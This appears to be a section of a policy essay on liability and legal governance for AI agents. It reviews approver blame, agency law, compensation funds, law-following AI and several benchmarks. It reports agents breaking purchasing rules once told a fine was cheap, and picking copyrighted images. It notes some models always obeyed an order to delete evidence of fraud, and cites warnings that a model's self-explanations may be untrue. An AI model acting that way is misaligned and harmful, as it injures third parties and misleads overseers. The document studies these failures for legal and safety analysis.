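Keeping good records can increase a firm's liability even when the monitoring that produces them reduces harm. Suppose a free monitoring tool would cut the chance of a $1 million loss from 1% to 0.6%, but its logs would raise the victims' chance of proving their case from 30% to 90%. Expected harm would fall by $4,000, but the firm's expected liability would rise from $3,000 to $5,400. A firm that cared only about its own costs would therefore not install the tool.

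Courts can reverse this incentive by drawing conclusions against firms whose records are missing. If victims also won 90% of the time when the firm had kept no logs, going without the tool would cost the firm $9,000 on average, so the firm would install it. Company law also puts some pressure on firms. Blycha and colleagues point out that directors must maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. They add that this duty covers harm from agents that employees use without permission, since directors ought to know that such use is widespread.

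The records must also show what they appear to show. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 violations and found that the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. That is good evidence that the agent had access to the rule, but not necessarily of why it broke the rule. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's plausible explanation of its own decision may not be true. The two models that most often broke the rule without mentioning it were also among the four most compliant, so the most compliant models were not always the easiest to audit.

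### The person who approved the action

A human approver can protect the public, but can also become someone to blame. An employee who approves a command may have seen only a string of letters and digits and had two seconds to decide. The employer usually has to pay for the employee's mistake anyway, so the blame mostly affects the employee's job. A customer who approves an action may also lose compensation, because the developer can argue that the customer agreed to it, and in most American states a claimant's own carelessness reduces the damages.

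The Hand formula suggests that an approval prompt should count as a precaution only to the extent that it reduces the probability of harm. A firm that knows how few dangerous commands people refuse can't reasonably rely on the prompt alone. But if the approver had a clear description of the command, enough time and the power to refuse, it would be fair for that person to bear some of the loss.

The firm that uses an agent may also not know about failures that the model's developer knows well. Reed and colleagues want regulators to keep that firm primarily responsible, but also to hold suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. By that measure, an approver who lacked both information and control would bear very little responsibility.

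### Existing law with better engineering

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that existing law and technical governance are enough, without urgent new regulation, if developers keep improving value alignment, which means training AI systems to act in line with human values. They use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to list problems for engineers to solve, such as an agent exceeding its authority. A human agent may need the threat of a penalty to stay within its authority, but software can use a shop or a bank only through the interfaces they provide, and an interface can reject an order.

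They also find that current alignment methods neglect two requirements of agency law, the duty of loyalty and the ban on undisclosed conflicts of interest, and they would add both to training. They want agents to explain their actions so that users can correct a mistake, or prevent it if they see the explanation first.

Ordinary commerce offers some support for their view. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honored the wrong prices his AI system had quoted to customers and kept testing the software. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statements. Even the PocketOS deletion supports them in part, because Railway fixed the problem by changing its interface. But the interface had accepted the command before that change, which shows that it rejects only what somebody has thought to forbid.

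These examples involve businesses and their own customers. A stranger harmed by an agent has no contract and no interface to configure, and may live in another country.

### The case for stronger compensation

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* is about strangers harmed by AI agents. It argues that research has concentrated on prevention, which cannot anticipate every harm, and has neglected what victims should receive. It looks for models in other dangerous or international activities, such as vaccination and nuclear power. The tools used there include strict liability, shared compensation funds and channeling, which places all liability on one party so that victims need not work out who was at fault.

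Suppose a company in Southeast Asia runs a medical chatbot on an open model that an American company built, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. Under current law, the patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company but an uncertain one against the American developer. A fund could pay the patient first and leave the companies to argue about how much each owes.

As with insurance, a flat contribution would give a careless developer no reason to improve, so contributions would have to depend on safeguards or past harm. Governments help compensate people injured by vaccines because vaccination protects the public, but it is less clear that it would be fair for taxpayers to cover the risks of a private product. The paper proposes no particular institution and says rival states are unlikely to agree on one easily.

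This position is compatible with most of what Desai and Riedl recommend, since a better interface doesn't make compensation unnecessary. The two differ mainly over how much harm will remain after the engineering improves, which neither work measures.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Another proposal would build legal limits into the agent itself. *Law-Following AI (2025)* argues that agents should be loyal to their users but refuse to act unlawfully for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their users more harm than good. The law would place duties on agents without giving them rights. The proposal does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. The paper argues most confidently for obedience to constitutional law, central criminal law and basic tort law, and for applying the proposal to agents that exercise government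 power.

Liability may also fail completely when the government uses AI agents. In the paper's example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI system ran the prison, he might have no claim, because the system is not a "person" under the law that allows such suits and the state may be immune. The paper therefore proposes that agents in such roles pass a test of how well they follow the law before the government deploys them.

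The purchasing experiment shows why it matters whether an agent follows the law or acts as a henchman. With a firmly worded rule and no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, about the same as the extra cost of a certified supplier. Compliance fell in seven models, most sharply in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where it dropped from 100% to 34%. These models seem to have treated the fine as a price. A penalty too weak to deter a company can therefore also make an agent less likely to comply, if someone tells the agent about it.

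### What tests of law-following have found

*Law-Following AI* concedes that it is unclear how well current systems follow the law. In one of the first tests, *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models harmless requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of runs, and giving one of them the text of the relevant law made little difference.

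*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared eleven models with 176 people. Each had to choose a picture from a pool of 200 for a website, a piece of merchandise or a presentation. Half the pictures were free to use and half were under copyright, as shown by a notice in each file's data. The table gives the share of choices that broke copyright law, as a range across models and tasks.

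| What the request said | People | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licenses | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

With a neutral request, the models broke the law only slightly less often than someone picking a picture at random, who would break it half the time. In about 45% of the violations that Hui and colleagues examined closely, the agent had never opened the file's copyright data. A direct instruction helped a great deal, but people who received the same instruction did better than any model. Proprietary models also broke the law less often when told not to worry about it, perhaps because the mention of licenses prompted them to check.

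Refusing serious crimes may be easier for some models. *I must delete the evidence (2026)* describes a test in which a chief executive told an agent to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Two Claude models refused every time, while Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed. Developers can therefore build agents that disobey such orders, but a buyer can't assume they have done so.

In the purchasing and copyright tests, the law was clear and the agent only had to look up a fact. An ordinary blocking control could have done this more reliably, for instance by rejecting any order to a supplier without a certificate. Law-following agents would be most useful where no simple rule exists, and the tests provide little evidence about such cases.

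### Who interprets open-ended law

Many legal duties depend on words such as "reasonable" or "fair". *Law-Following AI* considers letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but warns that the agent could reach strange conclusions and act on them. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide. But some questions about government power never reach a court, and the prediction must ignore the agent's ability to hide evidence or bribe a judge.

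Using courts as the authority also concentrates power. If every agent followed the latest ruling, one trial judge's decision, even a mistaken one, could change the behavior of all of them overnight. The paper suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* adds that developers should test whether models use accepted methods of legal interpretation, since a model can know the law and still apply it in a way no court would accept.

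The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, proposed by Blycha and colleagues, would have a person do much of the legal interpretation beforehand. A public register would tie each agent to an identified person or company, which would approve the agent's legal terms in advance. Software would check those terms before each act, and the terms could also incorporate the legislation and court decisions then in force.

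This design helps when something goes wrong, because a court could see who had approved which rule. It works best for definite terms, such as a ban on refunds above $500. If a term requires the agent to treat customers fairly, someone still has to decide what is fair in each case. The design lets software evaluate the meaning of such terms, which returns part of the interpretation to a machine. A company that writes its own terms may also favor itself.

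The architecture is still a design. Blycha and colleagues' open questions include evidence from real use and a formal account of how attackers might defeat it. They also acknowledge that some liability under ordinary law would remain, and that some people and agents would stay outside the system. The architecture would not make it easier to sue someone who runs an unregistered agent from a rented server.

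### Payment, findings and prevention

When a blocking control works, it prevents the harm, which a court order made afterwards cannot do. For example, a family keeps its photographs or a gym member keeps a place in a class, perhaps without learning that either was at risk. Nobody has to find the agent's owner, prove fault or hope that a defendant has money.

A technical control that misses a harmful action can't compensate the victim, but a court can order payment. Insurance and public funds can also pay, but they don't necessarily establish what went wrong or who could have prevented it. A trial can make a company produce its records and defend its choices in public, and other firms can learn from the judgment how much care to take. That reduces the uncertainty that distorts care in the model of Kolstad and colleagues. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, however, from which the public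 learns much less. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit gives a firm that has installed every required control a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed.
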